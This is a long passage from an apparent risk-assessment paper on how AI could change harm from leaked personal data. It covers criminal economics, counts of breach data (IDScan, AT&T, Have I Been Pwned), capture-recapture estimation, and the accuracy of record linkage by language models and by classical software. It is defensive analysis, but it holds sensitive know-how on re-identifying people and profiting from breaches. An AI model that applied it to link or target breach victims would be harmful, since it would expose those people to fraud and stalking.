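To learn about the cheaper records directly, investigators could draw a random sample from a lawful dataset and estimate what each record would be worth to a criminal. These estimates would be rough. Herley (2010) notes that wealth and fame have long tails, and that fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have above-average wealth, which favours something like a Pareto distribution. But in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) warns that rich people are not necessarily good targets, because the attacker has to be able to get the money out. Until someone has better data, investigators should publish the result under both distributions.

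### What the thief can know in advance

The threshold rule assumes that the thief knows what a record is worth before she spends *c* on it. If all the records look the same to her, she can only compare the cost with the average gain. In the illustration, she would exploit no records at a cost of $20 each and all one million at $1.99. Real thieves have some information and have to pay for more.

That payment can make the whole scheme unprofitable. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which will occasionally get a thief into a bank account. Finding the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth. A threat model should therefore separate the cost of screening, which the thief pays on every record, from the cost of working on the records she picks. Screening a million records at one cent each costs $10,000,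 which she can easily cover if she expects to clear several hundred thousand dollars before paying for screening, but not if she expects to clear $91.

Herley's 2012 paper treats the choice of victims as a classification problem. Some people are viable targets, whom it is profitable to attack, and the rest yield nothing. If the attacker can't tell them apart, attacking everyone is profitable only when the share of viable targets exceeds the cost of an attack divided by the yield from a viable target. If a viable target yields $500, for example, more than 4 per cent of people must be viable when an attack costs $20, and more than 0.4 per cent when it costs $2.

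When viable targets are rarer than that, the attacker needs to rank people accurately, and mistakes become expensive. If 1,000 of the million records are viable, a ranking system that finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others produces 900 real targets and 9,990 false ones. If an approach costs $10, she spends $121 for every real target she reaches. If the system wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent, she spends $21, even though each approach still costs $10.

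Carlini and colleagues are less worried about mistakes, arguing that if a language model's fabrications make 1 or 10 per cent of attempts fail, the attack loses only 1 or 10 per cent of its value. That is reasonable when the attacker already has a victim and a failed attempt costs almost nothing, but not when the attacker is searching through mostly worthless material. One of their experiments shows why. They had a model search a million random web images for sensitive financial ones. It flagged 210, of which 12 were real. At their estimate of about a cent an image, each real one cost more than $800 to find.

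### When cashing out is the bottleneck

A thief can hold thousands of valuable records and still be unable to turn them into money. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) describes this problem for American bank accounts. Federal rules limit a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if she reports it promptly, and the bank must cover the rest. Banks therefore make sure they can reverse any transfer that needs only a password. To get round this, thieves recruit money mules, many of whom believe they have found a real job, to receive the stolen money in their own accounts and send it on by an irreversible method.

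*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2012) gives the example of a $9,000 transfer from a victim's account to a money mule, who keeps $900 and forwards $8,100 to the thief. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who loses $8,100. The person who loses the money therefore may not be the person in the leaked record. Florêncio and Herley suspect that mules are mostly poor.

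Mules are also scarce. Florêncio and Herley quote an estimate from the network company Cisco that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every one that the available mules could handle. The journalist Brian Krebs found that most mules make a single transfer and that each is worth slightly less than $10,000 to a gang. Florêncio and Herley argue that because the supply of mules limits how many credentials gangs can use, stealing fewer credentials might not reduce the harm at all. By the same reasoning, a language model that finds more good accounts among the stolen credentials might not increase the harm.

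Suppose the thieves in the worked example have 50 mules, each able to handle up to $10,000, which caps the total they can extract at $500,000. With exponential gains, losses now rise 500-fold instead of 1,470-fold. With Pareto gains, they rise 37 per cent, from $365,000 to $500,000. Any further fall in the price of AI adds nothing to losses until the thieves find more mules.

It is unclear how widely this argument applies. Florêncio and Herley limited it to American consumers' bank accounts, and their evidence is more than a decade old. Carlini and colleagues mention that Bitcoin has since made illicit payments easier. Extortion also differs from stealing from a bank account, because the clinic patient who gives in sends the money herself. Collecting the money still seems to limit some criminals. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports on hackers who launch so many AI-based attacks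 that they have no time to collect the ransoms, but more automation may solve that staff shortage. A tester would do best to set a separate cap for each type of crime and check how much the result changes without it.

### Rivals and defenders

Leaked files are easy to copy, so the clinic's thief is unlikely to be the only person who has them. *Small World* (Herley, 2013) shows that several attackers pursuing the same population always extract less in total than one attacker working alone, and that the shortfall grows as good targets become rarer. Multiplying one thief's estimated takings by the number of thieves will therefore overestimate the total. It is less clear that victims benefit, because a patient may still receive threats from two thieves even if each earns less than they had hoped.

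Competition also lowers the value of what thieves steal. Florêncio and Herley's 2012 paper describes a market with no barriers to entry, in which newcomers keep arriving until the work pays no better than anything else. As attacks increase, banks and browser makers respond, and their response shrinks the pool of money. Defenders can also target the ranking stage. Herley suggested in 2014 that banks could create phantom accounts that look promising and waste the attacker's effort.

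Gains may therefore fall along with costs. Suppose that rivals and better defences halve every gain in the worked example while the cost drops from $20 to $2. With exponential gains, losses are then about $406,000, still some 400 times their old level. With Pareto gains, they are about $408,000, only 12 per cent above their old level. A laboratory test can measure the fall in cost fairly well, but not the response of rivals and defenders, which takes months or years. Its result is therefore closer to an estimate of the harm before anyone adapts.

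### Offenders who do not want money

Stalkers, extremists and governments may use the same records without expecting a profit. Carlini and colleagues leave such attackers out, partly because they think states already have all the resources they need for sophisticated attacks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) includes them in a study of attacks on the infrastructure that financial AI agents share. It distinguishes profit-seeking attackers from states that are nearly indifferent to cost and from people who only want disruption. It concludes that high costs deter most attackers but not the most dangerous ones, who determine the worst outcomes.

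A stalker with one victim in mind skips the ranking stage because he has already chosen her, and he skips cashing out because he wants her address, not money. Those two stages do most to hold back a thief, but they don't protect the stalker's victim. If anything stops him, it is that he can't do the linking himself or gives up before he finishes it. For a stalker, the threat model should record how likely he is to succeed and how long it takes, and leave out dollar gain.

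A government that wants to identify everyone on a list may not care what one person costs, but it still has a budget. At $60 a person, $60,000 buys 1,000 identifications, and at $2 it buys 30,000. The claim that AI adds little for states may be right about a single important target, whom they could always afford to investigate, but badly wrong about the 29,000 people the same budget would not have covered at the higher price.

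## Counting the leaked data

Under the threshold rule, predicted losses are proportional to *N*, the number of records a thief could work on. In the exponential example, the fall in cost added $1.47 million of losses for every million records. Journalists have reported the size of one breach as both 153 million driving licences and 13 million people. With the same invented gains, the added losses would be about $225 million for 153 million licences, or about $19 million for 13 million people with one record each.

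An error in *N* matters much less for the multiple by which losses grow, because it changes the figures before and after AI by the same proportion, unless set-up costs or a shortage of money mules also affect them. A tester without a reliable count can still report the multiple, but not the dollar losses.

Headline counts are usually too high because sellers copy, merge and resell the same files. A more useful inventory would include the number of distinct people in a leak, which fields it has for each of them and how old that data is. It would also include the share of records with a key, which is a field, such as a phone number, that can link them to other leaks.

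### From rows to people

In June 2025, news outlets reported that 16 billion passwords had been exposed. Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their email address is in a known leak, and obtained about 17 per cent of the material. Hunt explains in *That 16 Billion Password Story (AKA "Data Troll")* that the data came from many infostealer collections, not one breach. His portion had 2.7 billion rows. Each row pairs one person's email address and password with one website, so someone with a hundred accounts can fill a hundred rows. The same row also often appears in several files.

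Those 2.7 billion rows contained 109 million distinct email addresses. Have I Been Pwned already had 96 per cent of these addresses, which left 4.4 million new ones, or about one for every 600 rows. At the same ratio of addresses to rows, the whole 16 billion would contain about 650 million distinct addresses. Hunt expects the true number to be lower, because further files would mostly contain the same people.

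Other collections shrink in the same way. CPO Magazine's *Have I Been Pwned?* reports that the ALIEN TXTBASE logs, which Hunt processed in February 2025, had 23 billion rows and 284 million addresses. That is about 81 rows per address. A more recent set, described in Have I Been Pwned's *June 2026 Stealer Logs Data Breach* (2026), had hundreds of millions of records and 56 million addresses.

One large headline figure did hold up when checked. In *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed, and We Indexed Them All*, Hunt counted 1,957,476,021 distinct addresses in a collection of credential-stuffing lists, which are lists of stolen logins that criminals try on other websites. The breach-alert service Have I Been Pwned already held about 15 billion records. The number of people affected is smaller than the number of addresses, since many people have several. The share of the service's subscribers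 in the collection, 2.9 million of 5.9 million, may be a better guide to its reach, although people who sign up for breach alerts may be more exposed than most.

Official statistics count the notices sent to people whose data was breached. The Washington State Attorney General's *2024 Data Breach Report* (2024) counts 11.6 million notices sent to residents, the highest total since 2016. The state has only about eight million residents, so some must have received more than one. The total is good evidence that breaches affecting Washingtonians have become more common or larger, but we can't tell from it how many residents were unaffected.

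### The 153 million driving licences

The 153 million licences went on sale at the end of August 2026 on a criminal service called Nexus. Krebs (2026), in *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses*, found that a blank search returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each, or about 172 million records. This roughly matches the seller's total for all types of document. But the page count comes from the seller's own software, and the total is a count of records rather than people. About 1.1 million of the licences are Canadian.

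Krebs had better evidence that the records were real. He asked more than a dozen friends and relatives for permission to look them up, and found records for nine of them. All nine confirmed that they had been travelling on or very near the dates attached to their scans. Several had hired cars, which led him to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks identity documents for car-hire firms, cannabis shops and other businesses.

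IDScan confirmed in its *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) that an intruder had access to part of its cloud storage from 4 April to 2 September 2026, but it didn't say how many people were affected. According to *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans for sale* (Smalley, 2026), the company posted the first version of the notice on 4 September with an instruction to search engines not to index the page. Anyone compiling an inventory from company notices could easily have missed it.

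The company gave its first estimate in a filing of 17 September to the attorney general of Illinois. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that IDScan put the number of people at 13 to 15 million, called the estimate preliminary and did not explain its method. The company also said it had not seen the complete stolen set. Later that month, *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) gave the figure as 13 million. The larger number was still in use in November, when *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* (Smalley, 2026) referred to scans of more than 150 million people's licences and other documents.

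Both numbers could be right if each person had 10 to 12 licence records on average. That is possible, because a cannabis shop may scan a regular customer's licence on every visit, but nobody has published evidence for it. Krebs's lookups give some reason to think the company's estimate is too low. Fifteen million people are about 4 per cent of the population of the United States and Canada, so a random dozen would probably include one of them or none, and he found nine. But his friends and relatives were not a random sample, and those who travel and hire cars were far more likely to be in the data. For now, an inventory should list the leak as a confirmed breach with two figures: the company's preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million people and the seller's claim of 153 million records.

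### Old records with new joins

Leaked data can become more dangerous without a new theft. In August 2021, someone offered what they claimed were 70 million customer records from the American phone company AT&T, as Hunt recounts in *Inside the Massive Alleged AT&T Data Breach*. The data became freely available in March 2024. It included names, addresses, phone numbers, birth dates, Social Security numbers and 49.1 million email addresses, according to Have I Been Pwned's *AT&T Data Breach* (2024).

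In May and June 2025 the data appeared again. CyberInsider's *AT&T Investigating New Leak of 86 Million Customer Records with Decrypted SSNs* reported 88.3 million entries, 86 million of them unique, and wrongly described the Social Security numbers as decrypted. ComplexDiscovery's *AT&T Repackaged Data Leak 2025* (2025) includes a correction, based on information from AT&T, that the Social Security numbers and birth dates were already readable in the 2024 release, but in separate files. Someone had since joined those files to the customer records.

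Even after duplicate rows were removed, the number of records did not match the number of people. Tom's Guide's *New AT&T data leak links previously exposed info to Social Security numbers* reports about 48 million distinct phone numbers in the 86 million records, because the same number could appear with several addresses. In 2024, AT&T had put the number of affected current and former customers at about 73 million.

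A count of newly stolen facts would be at or near zero for the 2025 release. But the release listed nearly 44 million Social Security numbers with their owners' names and birth dates, so thieves no longer had to link those themselves. This also leaves less for AI to add. A tester who gives both groups the separate 2024 files would credit the model with linking that is already done for any thief who has the 2025 version.

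An even larger file began circulating privately in February 2026. Malwarebytes' *AT&T breach data resurfaces with new risks for customers* (2026) reports roughly 176 million records, with up to 148 million Social Security numbers, some of them only the last four digits, and birth dates for around 75 million people. These figures come from a company that sells security software, and nobody has explained why the record count is more than twice the number of customers AT&T had acknowledged.

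Totals for each field don't show how many records have both. If each birth date belongs to one record, the overlap could be anywhere from 47 million (148 + 75 − 176) to 75 million. An impersonator needs the combination, so analysts should count complete sets of fields as well as individual ones. The same file has email addresses for about three-quarters of its records and phone numbers for a similar share, so most records have at least one possible key.

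A key is useful only if another leak also contains it. An inventory should record the share of keys that appear in other leaks and whether those leaks add any new fields. Most of the addresses in the "16 billion" material were already in Have I Been Pwned, but a match that only repeats the same password gives a thief no new information about the person.

Document dumps are harder to count because they have no columns. Lab 1, a company that sells analysis of exposed data, used AI agents to classify 141 million files from 1,297 incidents. It found personnel data in 82 per cent of incidents, Social Security numbers in 51 per cent and bank statements in 49 per cent. These are a vendor's figures, and they describe incidents rather than people, so an incident with one Social Security number counts the same as an incident with a million. All the files were publicly available, so the sample leaves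 out dumps that thieves kept to themselves or that companies paid to keep private.

### Estimating the people no list contains

Even a careful count covers only the files an investigator knows about. Ecologists, who can't count every fish, estimate the total by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. This method, called capture–recapture, also works on lists of people.

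Suppose that two leaked lists contain 600,000 and 400,000 distinct people, and that 240,000 people are on both. Together the lists cover 760,000 people. Of those on the second list, 60 per cent are also on the first (240,000 ÷ 400,000). If the second list is a fair sample of the whole population, the first list must contain about 60 per cent of that population, which is therefore 600,000 ÷ 0.6, or 1,000,000. In general:

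*estimated population = (people on list 1 × people on list 2) ÷ people on both*

About 240,000 people are on neither list, and who they are depends on where the lists came from. If two criminals compiled the lists independently from the same underground markets, the missing people are probably in leaks that neither criminal had found. If the lists came from two breached shops, the estimate covers everyone who might have shopped at either, and many of the missing people may never have had anything stolen.

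The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. With leaked data it usually does, because someone with two hundred online accounts is more likely to be in any given leak than someone with three. Suppose, for illustration, that the true population is a million, half of them heavy internet users and half light users:

| | Heavy users | Light users | Total |
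|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of being on list 1 | 90% | 30% | |
| Chance of being on list 2 | 70% | 10% | |
| On list 1 | 450,000 | 150,000 | 600,000 |
| On list 2 | 350,000 | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| On both | 315,000 | 15,000 | 330,000 |

The lists are the same size as before, but the overlap has grown from 240,000 to 330,000. The formula now gives about 727,000 people, which is 27 per cent too low. Most of the people it misses are light users, who rarely appear on either list.

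Copying has the same effect, as in Have I Been Pwned's figures. *Have I Been Pwned Adds 284 Million Stolen Accounts* (Parvez, 2025) reports that 69 per cent of the addresses in ALIEN TXTBASE were already in the database when Hunt added it. Treated as a recapture, that overlap would put the total number of leaked addresses at 1.45 times the number in the database. The "16 billion" material, with 96 per cent already known, would put it at only 1.04 times. The number of leaked addresses would not have fallen that far within a few months. Hunt noticed a lot of crossover between the two collections, and he had added the first before checking the second, so much of the second was not an independent sample.

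Other errors make the estimate too high. If the investigator misses a fifth of the true matches in the first example, perhaps because people gave different email addresses, the overlap falls to 192,000 and the estimate rises to 1,250,000. Lists from two rival phone companies would also overlap too little, since few people are customers of both. An investigator should remove copied records first, check a sample of the matches by hand and, where possible, use three or more lists to estimate some of the dependence between them. If the matching is accurate and the main remaining problem is that some people appear on every list, the result is best treated as a minimum.

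### How quickly each field goes out of date

A leak's age should come from dates in the data itself, not from the day someone published it. The AT&T data was already on sale in 2021, but it made news in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The scan of Krebs's licence dates from June 2025, more than a year before Nexus opened. Infostealer collections are harder to date because they often lack any record of when the malware infected a device.

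Age also affects some fields much more than others. The rates in this table are invented, and the last column applies them to a five-year-old leak.

| Field | What makes it useless | Share still valid after each year | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The owner changes it or closes the account | 60% | 8% |
| Card number | The card expires within four years | – | 0% |
| Mobile number | The owner gets a new number | 85% | 44% |
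| Home address | The owner moves | 90% | 59% |
| National identifier | Very rarely, the state replaces it | About 100% | About 100% |
| Birth date, medical history | Nothing | 100% | 100% |

Real rates are hard to find, even for passwords. In *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?*, Thomas, Li and colleagues (2017) worked with Google to study 1.9 billion stolen logins. They found that about 7 per cent of the breached passwords listed with a Gmail address opened that person's Google account, compared with about 25 per cent of passwords stolen by phishing. Most of the breached passwords came from other websites, so the 7 per cent reflects how often people reuse passwords as well as how often they change them. The figure is also nine years old, so it is better treated as historical than as a current rate.

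Later evidence is much more limited. When Hunt asked a handful of subscribers about the passwords listed with their addresses, several had last used them ten or more years earlier. Others were still using theirs, and one man's current password was his old one with two exclamation marks added. These replies are too few to estimate the rate at which people change their passwords, but they suggest that assuming a constant rate is too simple. Some people change their passwords promptly and others never do, so a small share of a very old list may still work.

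An outdated field can also still serve as a key for linking records. If the clinic and the shop both leaked their files in 2021, a phone number that a patient has since given up will still link her records in the two files, even though the thief can no longer call her on it.

Permanent fields can lose their value in other ways. The fact of the accountant's appointment won't change, but it gives a thief less leverage once she has left that employer. A Social Security number and a birth date help an impersonator only while institutions accept them as proof of identity, and Malwarebytes writes that many banks and phone companies still do. If they stopped, tens of millions of records would lose some of their value.

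The value of *N* therefore depends on the crime. An invented five-year-old leak with 100 million rows covers 25 million people. Half of them have a birth date and a national identifier on file, and 59 per cent of those still live at the address given, which leaves 7.4 million people whom a thief could impersonate. The leak also has passwords for 10 million people, but only about 800,000 still work. After another five years, about 4.4 million people could still be impersonated and about 60,000 passwords would still work. Because passwords go out of date so much faster, thieves have to keep stealing new ones, while identity records accumulate from one leak to the next.

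## Testing how well a model links records about one person

If the clinic's list and the shop's file both contain the accountant's phone number, ordinary software can already link her records, and a language model adds nothing. Linking is harder when she gave the shop an old number, or when the files contain only details that many people share, such as a surname. A test of what AI adds should concentrate on those harder cases and compare the model with good linkage software, not with a person working by hand.

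### From agreement to odds

Linkage software has to avoid comparing every record in one file with every record in the other, because a file of one million people and a file of 10 million make 10 trillion possible pairs. Blocking reduces the number by comparing only records that share some field, such as a postcode. If it splits both files evenly into 10,000 blocks, one billion pairs remain. But if someone has moved house and her postcode differs between the files, her records fall into different blocks and no later step can match them. Careful users therefore make several passes, each with a different blocking field.

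Within a block, the software compares records field by field. Names usually get a similarity score instead of a yes or no, because people misspell them. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, points out a weakness of these scores. A common one rates "Robert" and "Roberta" at 0.97 out of 1 but "Robert" and "Bob" at only 0.50.

The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard way of combining the comparisons in 1969. Their model gives each field two probabilities:

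- *m* is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. Typing errors and changes of address keep it below 1.
- *u* is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people.

When two records agree on a field, that field adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to their total match weight. When they disagree, it adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Because the weights are logarithms, adding them is the same as multiplying the ratios, so each field multiplies the odds that the two records match by its ratio.

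Suppose a tester has one record and knows that exactly one of 10 million candidate records belongs to the same person. The values of *m* and *u* here are invented, but a *u* of 0.00004 for birth dates is realistic because it equals 1 in 25,000, and there are about 25,000 days in 68 years.

| Field that agrees | *m* | *u* | *m* ÷ *u* | Weight | Odds of a match so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | | 1 to 10 million |
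| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | 9.9 | 1 to 10,500 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 0.00004 | 24,250 | 14.6 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.0001 | 8,000 | 13.0 | 18,400 to 1 |

A candidate with the right surname and birth date has only a 70 per cent chance of being the right person. Among 10 million people, the tester should expect one true match and 0.4 strangers who share both details by coincidence (10 million × 0.001 × 0.00004). If the postcode also matches, the candidate is almost certainly the right person.

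If the postcode disagrees, the odds of a match fall from 2.3:1 to 0.46:1, a 32 per cent chance. If the birth date and postcode agree but the surname doesn't, the odds are almost even, which is about right for a woman who may have changed her name when she married. Fellegi and Sunter's method accepts pairs above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one and leaves the pairs in between for a person to check.

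fastLink and Splink, the free programs that Dasanaike describes as the most widely used versions of the method, estimate *m* and *u* from the files, so users don't have to know them in advance. The programs start with a guess about which pairs match, calculate *m* and *u* from it, use those values to improve the guess, and repeat.

### Families, movers and Smiths

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fields are independent once we know whether the records belong to the same person. Relatives violate this assumption because they often share a surname and a postcode, and twins also share a birth date. In the example, independence implies that only about one person in 25,000 has a stranger who matches them on all three fields. If instead one person in 200 has a twin with the same surname and postcode, the odds are about 146 to 1, not 18,400 to 1. First names would usually distinguish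 the twins, but initials alone might not.

True matches can also break the assumption. Someone who moves abroad may change her address and phone number at the same time, and the model counts the two changes as separate pieces of evidence against a match.

The value of *u* is also an average over all surnames. If one person in 100 has the surname in question, the chance that two records with the same surname and birth date belong to the same person falls from 70 to 19 per cent. Software can correct for this by giving common names less weight, and a tester should check that the baseline does so before counting this correction as an advantage of a language model.

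### Unique records and real people

In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) estimated that 87 per cent of Americans had a unique combination of sex, postcode and date of birth. With county instead of postcode, the share fell to 18 per cent. Sweeney also bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. The city had 54,805 voters, but two sexes, five postcodes and a century of birth dates give 365,000 possible combinations, so many voters probably shared theirs with no one else on the list.

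The 87 per cent figure is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, calculated 61 per cent from the same 1990 census and 63 per cent from the 2000 census. Golle couldn't fully explain the gap, but suspected that the 1990 figures by postcode gave ages only in broad bands. Because Golle described the method in enough detail for others to repeat it, 63 per cent is the safer figure to use. If the year of birth replaces the full birth date, the same calculation gives 0.2 per cent, so a leak of ages is far less useful for linking than a leak of birth dates.

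Adding fields quickly raises the share of people who are unique. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98 per cent of people in Massachusetts unique.

Critics of such results object that being unique in a dataset is different from being unique in the population. Suppose an insurer publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers without names, and an employer finds exactly one that matches an employee's sex, birth date and postcode. The record might be the employee's. It might also belong to another customer with the same details, and the employee's record might be among the 99,000 the insurer didn't publish. Critics conclude that incomplete data gives everyone in it plausible deniability.

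Rocher and colleagues answered the critics by estimating how likely a given match is to be correct. They trained a statistical model on 1 per cent samples of American census data. When the model gave a record more than a 95 per cent chance of being unique in the whole population, it was wrong about 5 per cent of the time. They then applied it to the best-known case, in which Sweeney found the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, from his postcode, birth date and sex. Weld had a 58 per cent chance of being unique, and the match had a 77 per cent chance of being correct, since Sweeney could have picked the right man even if someone else shared his details. If the records had also shown that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8 per cent. The critics' doubts about matches on three fields were therefore reasonable, but people whose leaked records contain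 more fields have little protection.

Even a person whose details are unique can be impossible to link, because another file has to contain her name alongside the same details, and both files have to record them correctly. In a field test described in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013), Sweeney's team tried to name 579 volunteers in a genetics project who had given their postcode, birth date and sex. The team named 241 of them, or 42 per cent, which is well below Golle's 63 per cent. About 97 per cent of those names were right, counting nicknames as correct.

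One of the datasets Rocher and colleagues used was a leaked register of nearly all 48 million people born in Turkey before early 1991. Their university approved its use, and they replaced every distinct value with an arbitrary number. This doesn't change which records are unique, but it would make the data useless for testing a language model, because the model couldn't use what it has learned about how Turkish names are spelled. A substitute dataset needs realistic names and a hidden identifier that shows which records belong to the same person. American voter files have both, and researchers can obtain them legally.

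### Precision, recall and the size of the pool

Sweeney's 97 per cent is a measure of precision, the share of claimed matches that are correct. Recall, the share of true matches found, was about 40 per cent if every volunteer appeared somewhere in the public records. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

For this test, F1 is about 57 per cent.

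A user can trade precision for recall by lowering the threshold for accepting a match. *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system* reports on a commercial tool that searched for 849,157 patients of one Los Angeles health system in the records of another. At the strictest setting it matched 9 per cent of them, with an estimated precision of 100 per cent. At the loosest it matched 29 per cent, and precision was still 98.7 per cent. A hospital might prefer the strict setting, because mixing up two patients' records is dangerous. The clinic's thief only wastes an approach when a match is wrong, so she would choose the loose setting and triple the number of people she could link. A setting's F1 score is the same whoever uses it, so a tester should also report precision and recall at several thresholds.

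Averages can also hide differences between groups. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* tested a version of Fellegi and Sunter's method on four sources of Indiana health data and found F1 scores from 0.85 to 0.99 across racial groups. If a model mainly improves linkage for the groups with the lowest scores, the overall score will barely change, but people in those groups will lose some of the protection they had because their records were hard to link.

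False matches increase as the pool of candidates grows, because each extra person could match by coincidence. In the worked example, with the same records and software each time, a matching surname and birth date give a 96 per cent chance of a true match among one million candidates, 70 per cent among 10 million and 19 per cent among 100 million.

Most laboratory tests use small pools of candidates, so their results have to be extrapolated to larger ones. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) developed a formula for this in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*. If a method correctly identifies 99 per cent of people among 100 candidates and 80 per cent among 1,000, the formula predicts only 21 per cent among 10,000. They checked it against 476 sets of results. Forecasts for a pool ten times larger than the one tested were typically off by about 5 percentage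 points for exact matching and 10 for machine-learning methods, which include recognising people by their writing.

They also showed that the average amount of information in a dataset is an unreliable guide to how many people can be identified from it. A popular rule of thumb is that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth, since 2³³ is more than the world's population. But some people's details are much more common than others'. With an average of 40 bits, a method could correctly identify anywhere from 45 to 99 per cent of the world's people, depending on how unevenly the details are spread. Testers should therefore measure performance at several pool sizes instead of adding up the information in each field.

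### Language models against ordinary software

Dasanaike ran the most useful comparison for leaked data, because one of its tasks involves ordinary people. The task was to find 2,000 North Carolina voters who had changed address between 2023 and 2025 among one million voter records, using only their names and birth years. fastLink and Splink use the classical approach. EnsembleLink, Dasanaike's own method, combines small language models that anyone can download with traditional spelling comparisons. The program fuzzylink uses GPT-5.2 to label some pairs of records, then trains a matcher on those labels. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

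| Task | EnsembleLink | fuzzylink | fastLink | Splink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who moved | 97.5 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| The same, with a fifth of the true records removed | 96.1 | 94.3 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| Corrupted records of companies, products and publications | 83.2 | 77.9 | 64.8 | 66.3 |
| Names in six languages, matched to English | 75.9 | 49.3 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Language models added almost nothing when linking voter records, but they helped a great deal when the same name appeared in different scripts. Software that compares spelling can't match "Мириманов" with "Mirimanov" because the two have no letters in common.

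Removing a fifth of the true records matters because many people in one leak are absent from the next. Software that always picks the closest candidate will link these people to strangers, and a test in which everyone has a match would not show this. fastLink wrongly linked 1.8 per cent of the voters who had no true match, compared with 6.5 per cent for EnsembleLink and 8.8 per cent for Splink.

Dasanaike also altered voter records in one way at a time to see which changes mattered. The classical programs did about as well as EnsembleLink with light misspellings, dropped middle names or missing values. They did four to six points better with nicknames, which is surprising because spelling scores are bad at matching "Bob" to "Robert". Only EnsembleLink handled records with first and last names swapped or names written in Cyrillic. The differences were smaller when the records had more fields.

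A larger study seems more favourable to language models. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, collected 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists and similar public sources. The records typically have only five fields filled in. OpenSanctions' existing rule-based program scored an F1 of 91.3 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 99.0. In one of its mistakes, the program gave a match score of 0.98 to two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who had the same name but different fathers and national identity numbers. The models' mistakes were mostly missing matches between records in different scripts, or treating small typing errors as real conflicts. Transliteration may therefore be one of the hardest parts of the task for models, even if they are much better at it than software that compares spellings.

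The gap of nearly eight points exaggerates what the models add. About 77 per cent of the pairs in the benchmark are true matches, so a program that answered "same" every time would score 87.0. A third of all pairs are automatic matches that followed from an analyst's decision about another pair. OpenSanctions set its program to catch almost every possible match and leave the false ones to its analysts, so the program accepted about 62 per cent of the non-matching pairs. A stricter threshold or a Fellegi–Sunter program might have closed part of the gap, but Smith and colleagues didn't test either.

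The high share of true matches also makes it risky to apply the scores to a search through leaked data, where nearly all candidates are wrong. GPT-4o accepted about 4 per cent of the non-matching pairs. If blocking left 60 candidates for each person, only one of them right, GPT-4o would accept more than two strangers for every true match at the same error rates. Its precision would fall from 98.8 to about 30 per cent. Precision in a real search would probably be higher, because the benchmark's non-matching pairs are unusually hard and a model could choose the best of the 60 instead of judging each one separately. But a tester should check this by running the test with a realistic share of wrong candidates, not assume it.

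GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did slightly better than GPT-5.2 Pro, and a small open model that can run on a user's own hardware scored 98.2 per cent. Smith and colleagues tested the models on samples of different sizes, so small differences between their scores mean little. Still, the results suggest that a thief who needs help with this task gains little from the newest model. The baseline for a new model should include older models as well as classical software.

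Models can also help without comparing many records themselves. *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (2026) trained the same ordinary matchers on labels from people and on labels from a model. The matchers averaged an F1 of 0.937 with the model's labels and 0.916 with the human ones. Rules and matchers that data engineers had set up by hand averaged 0.894. The gain in accuracy is modest, but the model also spared people the work of labeling training pairs, which a test of accuracy alone would not measure.

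The information in the records limits how well any method can link them. *Exploring the Complexity of Real‐World Health Data Record Linkage* describes an attempt to link a cancer registry to insurance claims when the two had very few fields in common. Fellegi and Sunter's approach failed because nearly all pairs got similar weights. The best of the other methods, a conventional machine-learning program, reached 77 per cent precision and 81 per cent recall. A strong baseline should include such a program, trained on some labelled pairs.

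Much of the earlier research is hard to apply to leaked data. For example, the six common benchmarks in *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (2025) contain records of products and academic publications, but not of people.

### What a correct link costs

Neither of the two main studies gives a price per pair. Dasanaike reports that all the fuzzylink runs together cost about $245 in fees, including $2 for the North Carolina voters. The fee was less than a tenth of a cent per voter because GPT-5.2 labelled only a small selection of the pairs. EnsembleLink had no fees and took about ten minutes on one graphics processor to find 1,000 voters among a million. Smith and colleagues asked a model about every pair, and their two open models took roughly 25 and 70 seconds per pair. Even the faster model would take 25 minutes to check 60 candidates for one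 person one after another.

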